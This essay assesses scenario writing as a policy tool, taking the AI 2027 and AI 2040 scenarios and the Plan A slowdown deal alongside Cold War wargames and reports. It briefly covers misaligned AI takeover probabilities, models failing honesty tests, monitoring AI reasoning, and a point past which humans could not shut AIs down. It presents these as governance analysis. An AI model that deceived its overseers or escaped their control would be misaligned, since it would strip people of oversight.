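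The players in September included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. In October, George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, cited the game in a long memo against escalation. President Johnson began sustained bombing the following March anyway, and by 1968 more than 500,000 American troops were in Vietnam.

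SIGMA was right about the central point, that Hanoi would not give in. But its umpires had to decide how much damage the bombing did, and in 1964 an official with more faith in air power could reasonably have disputed their rulings. People remember SIGMA because its outcome came true, so a fair test of wargaming would also have to count the games whose outcomes never happened.

In June 1983, the wargame Proud Prophet tested American plans for war with the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly took part. Paul Bracken, a strategist who was also involved, described the game in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The American side used limited nuclear strikes, hoping to show resolve and bring about a ceasefire. The Soviet side responded with a massive attack, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges.

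Bracken credits the game with ending the Reagan administration's loose talk of limited nuclear war and leading it to abandon several of the strategies the game had tested. The timing fits, but other events that autumn could have had the same effect. In November, a NATO exercise, Able Archer, alarmed Moscow, and an estimated 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

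Senior officials took part in both games, so their presence can't explain why one may have changed policy and the other did not. The alternatives they had may explain it better. After Proud Prophet, Weinberger could drop plans that nobody had used and lose little. Johnson's advisers thought that giving up on bombing meant losing South Vietnam, and they came out of SIGMA with no other way to save it. A game in which racing for AGI ends badly may likewise do little to change the minds of officials who see no other way to deal with China.

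## Test a policy by writing a scenario for it

Officials who see no alternative to racing might listen if someone worked out an alternative in detail. That means starting with a policy and trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, rather than starting with a story such as AI 2027 and looking for a policy in it. The AI Futures Project calls this scenario scrutiny. Unlike scenario planning, it tests and strengthens a single plan. The group thinks most proposals for handling AGI would fail this test.

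### What the exercise exposes

Writing a scenario means repeatedly asking what happens next, which can reveal that a proposal has almost no content. Someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may be unable to say who would build it or who would vote. "Beat China to AGI" is similarly incomplete because it leaves out what to do after winning. With perhaps a year's lead, America would have to decide whether to sabotage Chinese AI programs, license its technology to Beijing, or just enjoy the growth until China caught up.

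Other proposals depend on a bad analogy with earlier automation. Retraining made sense when machines replaced some jobs and created others. In an AGI scenario, office workers retrain for manual jobs, and then automated researchers solve robotics and those jobs disappear too.

The writer also has to check that everyone in the story follows their incentives. Countries that sign a treaty to stop racing will probably look for ways around it, so the writer needs to say what they try and why it fails. "What if?" questions can reveal other optimistic assumptions. For example, what if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator?

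A policy can also fail to address the main problem. For example, a law making OpenBrain liable for damage would do little about its dilemma over Agent-4. Supporters could reply that liability is meant to address misuse by criminals, or that it is only one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. For a modest policy like this, it suggests finding a future in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that future is and how contrived the story leading to it had to be.

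The group's best example comes from its own work. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. But a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist yet. So the group added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story. This also changed what it wanted governments to do now.

Even a one-page story can help test a policy. Suppose a law requires companies to stop using any model that fails a government honesty test. In the story, the leading company's best model fails in August. The company disputes the result, and the testing office has twelve employees and no second test. China is three months behind, so the president signs a national security waiver and the company keeps using the model. The law's author now has to add a second test, and either limit the waiver or explain why a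 president wouldn't use it.

### What a pass is worth

The AI Futures Project considers it "a big red flag" if nobody can write a plausible story in which a policy solves the hard problems, but a plausible story doesn't show that the policy is good. The group compares the story to the blueprint a builder has to submit with a bid. The client can reject a bid that lacks a blueprint, but wouldn't hire a builder just for having one.

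You learn more when a proposal fails this test than when it passes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 percent of proposals would work, and a skilled team can write a plausible success story for 95 percent of those and for 60 percent of the rest. A proposal that passes then has a 28 percent chance of working, up from 20, and one that fails has a 3 percent chance. The figures depend on how strict the test is, and if the team could write a convincing story for any proposal, passing would be no evidence that it would work.

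Failing to write a scenario for a policy isn't conclusive either, because the writer may be at fault. The AI Futures Project gave up on writing a story with a long international pause for AI 2027, but later published one.

The method has costs, which the AI Futures Project admits:

- A story follows one path, so it doesn't show how confident the author is in each step. It would be awkward to write that the United States nationalizes AGI "with 38% probability".
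- It also doesn't show which details the plan depends on, so critics may spend their time on trivial ones.
- Busy officials can scan a list of principles much faster than they can read a story.
- Writing the story can make authors more confident while they are still confused about parts they skipped over. Outside reviewers can help find those parts.
- Authors may become too attached to one future. The group thinks this may be the biggest risk, and recommends choosing policies that would also work in many others.

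### The deal in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a full-length scenario that tests the group's own proposal. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but a deal called Plan A delays it until 2040.

Hamamoto (2026) summarizes the plot in *What Is AI 2040?*. AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the new president proposes that the world stop racing. China accepts. Owners of large datacenters and their suppliers declare their purchases and sales, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training runs stop. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. Most of the world has joined the agreement, now called the Consortium.

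Research restarts in 2030 under new rules. AI improves until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field, and then governments pause development again. Researchers spend the next few years using these AIs to work on alignment. In 2040 people begin handing over so much to AIs that humans could no longer shut them all down, and development of superintelligence resumes.

The deal is meant to work even if the two governments don't trust each other. Under "total research transparency", companies publish nearly everything about how they train AI, except the finished models' weights. Outsiders can then spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties, and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. The Consortium also steers companies toward larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because governments can switch off a datacenter but can't recall an algorithm once it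 has leaked.

To discourage cheating, China and the United States each build their new datacenters where the other could easily destroy them. China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese datacenters, and China would destroy them rather than lose them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War idea that neither side will fire first if both would be destroyed.

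### Five plans and their odds

AI 2040 compares Plan A with four other choices the president could make in 2029. In Plan B, the United States merges its labs and sabotages China's AI program. By 2031, the president must either trust the AIs or escalate toward war. In Plan C, the leading lab uses some of its lead to work on safety, and in Plan D everyone races. Plan S halts the development of more capable AI indefinitely.

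Hamamoto reports the estimates from the group's supplement comparing the plans. The first three columns of figures are Lifland's medians, assuming the United States starts attempting the plan in early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from an automated coder to an AI capable of taking over. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Misaligned AI does not take over | Great future | Chance that this plan happens |
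|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: Sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: Slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: Leading lab spends some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: Race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The supplement's table doesn't include Plan S. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

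The last column is easy to confuse with the others. The first version of Hamamoto's article gave 42 percent as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, but the figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States tries Plan A. All five authors think the United States is unlikely to try Plan A and consider Plan D the most likely.

Together, the columns show what advocacy for Plan A could achieve. Suppose a campaign raised Plan A's chance from 5 to 15 percent, and Plan D's chance fell by the same amount. On Lifland's numbers, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 0.10 × (72 − 25), or 4.7 percentage points. That would be a huge benefit if the estimates are right, although some other plan would still most likely be the result.

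The authors disagree much more about racing than about Plan A. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70 to 81 percent under Plan A, but from 10 percent (Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Greenblatt) under Plan D. Kokotajlo therefore thinks Plan A would improve the odds by at least 60 percentage points, while Greenblatt thinks it would improve them by at most 26. Someone with Greenblatt's view should be willing to give up less to get the deal.

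The deal might also fail after both countries signed it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario authors' own analysis gives the deal a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6 percent a year, and slightly more than half over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. The published story, in which the deal survives, therefore represents slightly less than half of the futures in which governments adopt Plan A. Since the chance of adoption is 3–15 percent, the chance that the deal happens and stays in good shape for ten years is about 2 to 8 percent.

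A good policy is worth recommending even to an audience that probably won't listen, as Kokotajlo told Axios. According to Lawfare, he also soon changed his mind about how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

The 48 percent figure matters more for the choice between Plans A and S. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, but they expect that a halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Since Plan A has about an even chance of serious trouble over the same period, durability alone is a weak reason to prefer it. Their better argument for Plan A is that researchers would learn more about alignment before a collapse, because they would have more capable AIs to study.

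Nate Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts this. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the best hope for Plan A is that it produces evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

In the comparison, the authors refer readers to the race ending of AI 2027 for Plan D and to its slowdown ending for Plan C. They describe Plan C as "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". The slowdown ending, which is behind the green button, is therefore one of their less favored options and not their recommendation.

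### Recommended, predicted or just convenient

The AI Futures Project says that adopting Plan A is a recommendation and that its effects are predictions. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) said when announcing it in *AI 2040* that they think the plan is "plausible enough to aim for".

Richard Ngo calls the result an optimistic forecast. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo objects that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, Ngo would prefer a much slower handover to AIs, and readers can't tell from the story whether the authors chose 2040, the year in the title, because they like it or because they think nothing slower is feasible.

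Remarks outside the main story support Ngo's objection. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that superintelligence follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". If trustworthy AIs said in 2040 that they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them until 2100. Other details have a different status again:

| Detail in AI 2040 | Status |
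|---|---|
| The United States and China adopt the deal | Recommended, but not expected |
| What happens afterward | Predicted |
| America keeps making good choices | Assumed |
| In 2032 each American adult gets a $45,000 dividend, and people abroad get $1,200 on average | Included for realism, though the authors don't think it is fair |
| Governments heavily tax persuasion by AI | Proposed, but the authors want a better idea |
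| Superintelligence soon follows the handover | Convenient for the plot |

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* partly concedes the point. It expresses regret that description and recommendation weren't separated more clearly, and says a supplement on the plan's assumptions was written partly for this reason. It also describes the problem as inherent in the format. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks that refusing to tell such stories would be worse. But labels in the margin, like those in the table, would have been easy to add and would have answered much of Ngo's complaint.

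### The politics that the story takes for granted

Friedman argues that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. In the story, an alarmed president quickly gets the labs, the datacenter owners and the rest of the government to cooperate. In reality, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and the Senate must consent to treaties.

Part of this is a misunderstanding of the test. To find out what a policy would do, an author has to suppose that someone adopts it, just as a drug trial has to give patients the drug. Astral Codex Ten explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when that would help them.

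Friedman's objection is stronger for the years after 2029. The authors assume much more than one decision, because America makes only good choices throughout the story. The deal has to survive at least two presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036, and a new president who wanted to race could end it. In the later chapters, the authors are therefore predicting what Plan A would do under a series of unusually wise governments. A harder test would let the American government follow its own incentives after signing the deal.

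Friedman also questions whether China and the United States could agree on terms. Plan A attracts China by opening up American research and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, but those are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. China would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Inspectors can't resolve this disagreement, because they can only check whether each side is keeping to terms it has already accepted.

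Mowshowitz replies that agreements often look impossible until shortly before people sign them, and that there is a lot to gain from this one. He also points to the pandemic, when governments did things that would have sounded absurd a few months earlier. These examples show that political limits can move quickly, but they won't necessarily move toward a treaty. Fear of China could just as easily push Washington toward sabotage.

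Friedman would start smaller, with crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian datacenters and concessions that either side could reverse, and would treat Plan A as a distant endpoint. These steps are easier to imagine, but the authors expect superintelligence by about 2030 if there is no deal. Friedman should therefore write a scenario too, showing how small steps would add up to enough protection in time.

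### Disputes between the two governments

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn found a gap by reading one scene closely. The scene is set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators approve of the research, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

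1a3orn objects that a real agreement would have rules for settling such a dispute. Without them, the two countries could only argue or destroy each other's datacenters, and they might refuse to sign. Nuclear deterrence also has clearer signals, since radar can detect missiles, whereas the sign that AI has become dangerous might be a majority view on a panel of experts who often disagree.

One of AI 2040's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even an unstructured deal would be better than racing. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why two wary governments would accept the deal. Writing the scene still exposed this gap, as scenario scrutiny is supposed to, whereas a summary that mentioned only "joint regulation" would have hidden it.

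1a3orn also doubts that China will feel it needs a deal. The American lead in AI is perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, robots and electricity. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But both countries have to want one at the same time.

The third objection concerns privacy. Plan A lets governments monitor the datacenters that run AI. It also caps computing that comes with a full guarantee that nobody keeps users' data at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a millionth of the 100 billion for computing without that guarantee. The author thinks surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and added in reply that Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private computing and without its ban on publishing advanced models' weights. Readers could not have known from the story that neither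 restriction is essential to the plan.

### Planning and trial and error

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to the method. He thinks it is easy to design a scenario that favors a particular outcome, and that the detail creates a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that coherence is hard to achieve, since ideas its authors liked often turned out to conflict with other parts of the story. Both can be right, because looking for contradictions removes some bad plans, but a story without contradictions can still start from false assumptions.

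Krier would rather let societies learn by trial and error, with extra precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons. The authors reply that Plan A allows more of this, because it gives people about ten more years to experiment before superintelligence, while a race would leave a few months at most. This is a good answer if a race would be that fast. Krier doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden, uncontrollable leap, so he has less reason to support Plan A for the extra time.

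He also worries about giving governments network taps and the power to shut down most training. The authors say that the American president can already take control of an AI company or block its products. But a commenter pointed out that a president who did so would lose political support and might lose in court. A permanent system of taps would be easier to abuse than an emergency power that a president has to fight to use.

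Several of these disputes depend on whether superintelligence is near. Vitalik Buterin, quoted by Mowshowitz, noticed that it arrives by 2040 in every AI 2040 scenario unless people make an enormous effort to stop it. Comparing the five plans can't help someone who doubts this, because all five assume it. Mowshowitz supports serious work on Plan A, but agrees that anyone who expects no superintelligence soon should oppose it, since it would then bring very little benefit for the sacrifices it requires. Buterin isn't sure whether superintelligence is near. He suggests that the two sides agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear.

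## Check the method against its Cold War record

It may take years to learn whether a strategy based on AI 2027 or AI 2040 was good. The vivid scenarios of the Cold War are easier to judge, because analysts have since counted the missiles and interviewers have asked former Soviet officers what they believed. The four grades of influence that apply to AI 2027 (read, cited, argued from and acted on) also apply to these scenarios.

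### NSC-68 and the danger of 1954

In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the work, and in April his team sent Truman a secret paper called NSC-68. Drew (1994) reprints it with related documents in *NSC-68*. The team expected the Soviet stockpile to grow from 10–20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 to 200 in mid-1954. They assumed that about half would reach their targets and that 100 hits would seriously damage the United States. They therefore called the day the Soviets would have 200 bombs a "critical date".

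The National Security Council's *NSC 68* warned in its chapter on atomic weapons that the Kremlin "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth" once it thought a surprise attack could cancel out America's atomic superiority. So two large arsenals could encourage a war instead of deterring one.

People later remembered the paper as a forecast of war in 1954. In a 1993 speech that Drew includes, Nitze denied that it was one. He said the team didn't believe Moscow had a date in mind, but thought 1954 would be more dangerous if America did nothing. Readers remembered the year but forgot that condition, much as they later did with 2027.

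Truman did not approve the paper in April, and asked what its proposals would cost. Nitze's team had deliberately left that out. The historian James Graham Wilson explains the omission in *NSC-68*, a chapter of his Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Nitze had about $50 billion a year in mind, while the defense secretary had promised to keep spending to about $13 billion. Nitze admitted in 1953 that with his figure in the paper, "we never would have gotten the concurrences". Then North Korea invaded the South in June. Truman approved the paper's conclusions in September and eventually endorsed a defense budget of $48.2 billion.

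NSC-68 counts as "acted on", but the Korean War was the main reason spending rose. Truman had the report for over two months before the war without changing the budget. NSC-68 probably had more effect on how the government spent the increase than on its size, since much of the money went to strengthening forces in Europe and elsewhere.

No attack came in 1954, but that doesn't show the warning was wrong, because America had rearmed by then. The estimates behind the warning are easier to check. The CIA had credited the Soviet army with 175 combat-capable divisions. Analysts later found that a third were at full strength, a third were at half strength, and a third had little more than a skeleton staff. If we count each half-strength division as half and leave out the last third, the total is equivalent to about 88 full-strength divisions.

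The government's leading experts on the Soviet Union, George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, also thought the drafts exaggerated Moscow's desire to expand. Bohlen believed Soviet leaders cared most about staying in power at home, then about controlling their satellites, and only after that about spreading communism. Nitze changed the wording but never satisfied them.

### The Gaither Report and the missile gap

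In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a panel chaired by H. Rowan Gaither reported to President Eisenhower's National Security Council. More than ninety people took part, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and the study grew out of a question about civil defense. The *Gaither Report* (1957) warned that the Soviets might be able to attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by 1959. America's bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable" because they might not take off in time. The panel called for a reliable missile detection system and for bombers that could leave within 7 to 22 minutes. It also recommended spending $19 billion more on weapons and $25 billion on civil defense over five years.

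The main points soon reached the press, and fear of a "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 election. John F. Kennedy accused the administration of letting the Soviets get ahead. Intelligence agencies had contributed to the fear. A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, described three possible Soviet programs. Under the fastest, Moscow could be confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most of the bomber bases in its first salvo. The real force was closest to the smallest program.

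By September 1961 the agencies had much better evidence, including satellite photographs. Their new *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) made a "sharp downward revision", although Air Force intelligence disagreed. The table compares the new figures with earlier ones and with a later estimate that the Office of the Historian published.

| When the estimate was made | Date it describes | Operational Soviet ICBM launchers |
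|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | Mid-1963 | About 250 |
| After October 1963 | October 1963 | 105–120 |

The agencies concluded in September 1961 that the Soviet missiles were a grave danger to some American cities but only a limited threat to the bombers. The panel had therefore been wrong about when the bombers would be in danger, but it was right that they had too little warning. Officials could check the warning problem without knowing how many missiles the Soviets had, because an air force can time its own crews.

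The two parts of the report also had different effects. Eisenhower did more to protect the bombers but turned down the huge shelter program. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* says that Thomas Schelling and other strategists who studied surprise attack helped shape later decisions, such as keeping some bombers in the air. In a letter introducing its 1976 reprint of the Gaither Report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, the Joint Committee on Defense Production claimed that few documents had influenced American strategic thinking as much. The committee was introducing its own reprint, so it may have overstated the report's influence a little.

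### Team B and Soviet intentions

In 1976 CIA director George Bush let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, use the agency's secret data to write a competing assessment of the Soviet Union. Nitze was a member. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) describes Team B's view that Moscow was modernizing its missiles so that it could strike first.

A scenario made this view vivid. In it, Soviet missiles destroy most of America's land-based missiles in their silos. The president can still destroy Soviet cities but knows the Soviets would then destroy American cities, so he gives in. Podvig replies that the result of such an attack would have been highly uncertain and that America's remaining forces would still have been formidable. Even if Moscow had been able to carry out the attack, it probably couldn't have gained anything politically by threatening it.

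The best evidence about what Moscow wanted comes from interviews with former Soviet defense officials in the last days of the Soviet Union, published by the National Security Archive, a research group. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), the Soviet high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be. A 1968 Defense Ministry study had found that Moscow couldn't win one even by striking first. Retired officers may want to look peaceful, but that motive is less likely to have shaped an internal study from 1968. William Burr, an analyst at the archive, concluded that Team B was wrong and that the CIA's own analysts had also misunderstood Soviet thinking.

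Nitze and other critics of President Carter certainly argued from Team B's work, warning for years that the Soviets were pulling ahead. Several of them later joined the Reagan administration. It is much harder to show that Team B caused the military buildup of the 1980s, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's long-held views could also explain it.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing bad habits among analysts, such as mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do. That criticism can be right even if Team B's own conclusions were wrong. In a memo from the CIA's files, an official who discussed the episode wanted a new study to separate "what we know, what we think, and what we can only conjecture about". Readers of AI 2027 could sort its claims the same way.

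### Kahn and invented precision

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, thought people should imagine nuclear war in far more detail. Christianity Today's *How to Think the Unthinkable* (2005) quotes a description of his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) as the first widely read study that "dramatized how a nuclear war might begin, be fought, and survived". Kahn argued that nuclear war could take many forms and that preparation could greatly reduce the number of deaths, while many people at the time assumed it would kill nearly everyone.

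Kahn's later book *On Escalation* (1965) arranges conflict on a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis that may be mostly for show to an all-out "spasm" in which both sides fire everything they have. The ladder gave officials words for the steps in between. Arms Control Wonk's *Herman Kahn* (2009) quotes Kahn's aim of creating "propaedeutic and heuristic" methods, meaning methods that introduce a subject and help people explore it. He didn't claim that a war would follow the rungs in order.

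Kahn defended scenarios in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) by arguing that they make analysts deal with details they could avoid in an abstract discussion. Lifland gives much the same reason for the specific claims in AI 2027. The Harvard Crimson's reviewer, in *What If the Russians Tomorrow*, thought Kahn's precision set him apart from other writers on strategy.

Critics thought Kahn's precision was often fake. One table in *On Thermonuclear War* says the American economy would need one year to recover from 2 million deaths, ten years from 20 million and a hundred years from 160 million. A sympathetic account from the Hoover Institution points out that Kahn had real data on blast and radiation. But nobody had data on how a country rebuilds after losing 160 million people. His numbers look equally exact throughout, although the evidence weakens as the story moves from the explosion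 to the recovery. AI 2027 has a similar problem as it moves from trends in computing power to the plans of a superintelligence, though it warns readers about this.

The critic Alan Shuttleworth made a related point in *Closed System*, joking that if everyone moved to the moon, a nuclear war on Earth would cause very few casualties. Kahn's conclusion that civil defense could save most people similarly depends on how much civil defense he assumes. James Newman, reviewing Kahn's book in Scientific American, called it "a moral tract on mass murder" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, 2005). That objection concerns Kahn's tone and purpose more than whether he was right.

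Kahn had many readers and started many arguments, but his book is hard to credit with a particular decision. The Gaither panel had recommended civil defense spending four years before President Kennedy's 1961 push for fallout shelters, the decision that would otherwise fit best. Nobody has been able to test Kahn's main claim. The closest thing to a test was the wargame Proud Prophet, in which the Soviet side skipped most of the steps on Kahn's escalation ladder.

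### *Red Alert* and the hotline

Novelists were also writing about how a war might start. In *Red Alert* (1958), which Peter George published under the name Peter Bryant, an American general sends nuclear bombers to attack the Soviet Union without permission. Schelling praised the book in his essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, available on the Air & Space Forces Magazine website. He complained that another novel paid little attention to how its war began, but said *Red Alert* carefully worked out what the general would need, including a few lucky breaks.

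The director Stanley Kubrick then decided to film it. In Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005), Schelling recalls spending an afternoon and evening with Kubrick, George and two other nuclear experts, trying to make the plot work. The original story depended on bombers, and within a few years it was no longer plausible because missiles were replacing them. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," Schelling said. They decided that starting one would take somebody crazy in the Air Force, and Kubrick turned the story into the comedy *Dr. Strangelove*.

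The documents suggest that the hotline between Washington and Moscow grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. That December, American officials wrote a working paper on reducing the risk that accident, miscalculation or failed communication would start a war. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, traces the hotline agreement, which the two countries signed in June 1963, to that paper. A popular account instead credits *Red Alert* with inspiring the hotline, and Schelling reportedly said that the book made governments more aware of the need for direct communication.

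The novel may have helped Schelling and others see the problem earlier. Showing that it led to the hotline would require evidence that the officials who wrote the paper got the idea from the book, directly or through someone else. No one has found that evidence yet, so the connection remains anecdotal.

### WarGames and Reagan's question

The link between the film *WarGames* (1983) and a presidential directive is much stronger. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it and described the plot to officials and members of Congress on June 8, 1983, according to MEL Magazine. An extract from Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* on the Barnes & Noble website says that Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week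 later Vessey answered that "the problem is much worse than you think".

Memos, working groups and studies followed. Fifteen months later, in September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications. This case reaches "acted on" because Kaplan traces the steps from the film to the signature. Most retellings rely on his account, though, so they don't independently confirm it.

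According to a 2016 MetaFilter post, *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War*, the filmmakers were advised by Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had worried about network security for decades. The film seems to have brought an expert's old warning to a president. Without the film, the government might still have acted on the warning, but probably later.

Reagan also used the film to raise a question, not as evidence, and Vessey's staff could answer that question by looking at the government's own computers. An official who has just read AI 2027 could do the same by asking whether spies could really steal a leading company's model in two hours, and then having experts try.

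### The Day After and Reagan's diary

Four months later, Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. In his diary entry for October 10, 1983, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". Such good evidence of a scenario's effect on a head of state is rare.

However, this evidence concerns only his mood. In the same entry, he concluded that America needed a deterrent and had to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which he already believed. Gizmodo points to a November entry in which he planned to present the film as a reason to continue his existing policy. Supporters of a nuclear freeze drew the opposite lesson from the film. People who agree that an outcome is terrible can still disagree about how to avoid it, as Vance and Kokotajlo do about AI.

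People sometimes credit the film for Reagan's later arms agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev, and it may have contributed, but so may many other events. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes briefings on nuclear war that Reagan received from 1981 onward. Weinberger and Vessey gave him another briefing two days before the broadcast, according to his diary. The NATO exercise Able Archer alarmed Moscow that same month, and Gorbachev took power in 1985.

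### Comparing the cases

The Gaither Report has two rows in the table because the panel was right about one thing and wrong about another.

| Case | What it claimed | Strongest evidence of influence | Did the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSC-68 | The danger of a Soviet attack would grow by 1954 unless America rearmed | Acted on, after the Korean War began | Some estimates were inflated; the danger is untestable |
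| Gaither Report, Soviet missiles | They could threaten the bomber force by 1959 | Argued from | No |
| Gaither Report, American bombers | They had too little warning to escape | Acted on in part | Yes |
| Team B | Moscow wanted to be able to strike first | Argued from | Probably not |
| Kahn | Preparation could make nuclear war survivable | Argued from | Untested |
| *Red Alert* | One general could start a war | Argued from; the hotline link is an anecdote | Plausible with bombers, less so with missiles |
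| *WarGames* | An outsider could break into military computers | Acted on | Yes, according to Vessey |
| *The Day After* | Nuclear war would destroy ordinary towns | Watched, with a documented effect on Reagan's mood | Untested, but few doubted it |

These cases fit the idea that scenarios are more useful for exposing a specific weakness that a government can fix than for supporting an estimate of an adversary's strength or intentions. The clearest successes in the bomber and *WarGames* cases both concerned America's own systems.

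One reason may be how long it takes to check a claim. Vessey needed a week, but intelligence agencies needed almost four years after the Gaither Report, and a new kind of satellite, to show that the missile gap didn't exist. Historians had to wait for the Soviet Union to collapse before they could ask its officers about Team B's claims. The harm from a mistake also varies. If *WarGames* had been wrong about military computers, the government would have wasted some staff time on an investigation, while a mistake about Soviet strength could waste billions of dollars and make Moscow more afraid.

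Parts of AI 2027 also differ in whether they can be tested. A company can hire people to try to steal its model weights, or check whether researchers can still read what its AI is thinking. Nobody can run a similar test of whether Beijing would keep to a pause, so a policy that depends on the answer needs more evidence than the scenario provides.

### Where the pattern fails

Fixing a real weakness can create new dangers. Keeping armed bombers in the air helped protect them from attacks on their bases, but two crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. NSDD-145 raised fears that the National Security Agency would gain power over civilian computer systems, and in 1987 Congress gave much of the responsibility for those systems to a civilian agency. Americans' lack of protection from nuclear attack was also a real weakness, but shelters for everyone would have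 been enormously expensive and might not have worked.

Pessimistic estimates of an adversary are sometimes right. In January 1950, Truman's advisers told him the Soviets were capable of building a hydrogen bomb, and he sped up American research. Nitze said in 1993 that the Soviets had started on theirs three months before Truman's decision. Estimates based on good evidence can also be accurate. In September 1961, the agencies forecast 75–125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, close to the 105–120 they later counted for October 1963.

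Sometimes officials needed to think harder about an adversary's intentions. During Able Archer, Soviet forces raised their alert level and suspended air traffic, apparently because some leaders feared the exercise was cover for an attack. According to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, American intelligence did not notice the scare at the time. A story from Moscow's point of view might have helped, much as the SIGMA wargames had given officials a view from Hanoi.

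A more accurate rule would therefore be based on whether officials can check a claim before they have to act, and on how much they would lose if it were false. Claims about their own country's systems are usually easier to check in time, and officials usually lose less if those claims are false.

### The scenarios nobody remembers

All of these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember a scenario if it seems to have changed something or was spectacularly wrong. Thousands of others were filed away or went out of print, and nobody knows how many of them were right.

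Selective memory could produce the whole pattern by itself. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officials read 100 scenarios about weaknesses in their own systems and 100 about an adversary, and that 30 of each kind are helpful. People like telling stories about a warning that led to a clever fix, so they remember 10 of the 30 helpful scenarios about weaknesses but only 2 of the 70 that wasted a few weeks. With the scenarios about an adversary, they remember expensive false alarms, so 14 of the 70 unhelpful ones become famous, but only 3 of the 30 helpful ones do. A historian would then find that 10 of the 12 famous scenarios about weaknesses had helped (83 percent), compared with 3 of the 17 about an adversary (18 percent), even though the true rate for both is 30 percent.

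Secrecy also distorts the record. NSC-68 stayed secret until 1975, and governments may still be hiding scenarios that led to successful fixes, because describing a fix can reveal the weakness it addressed.

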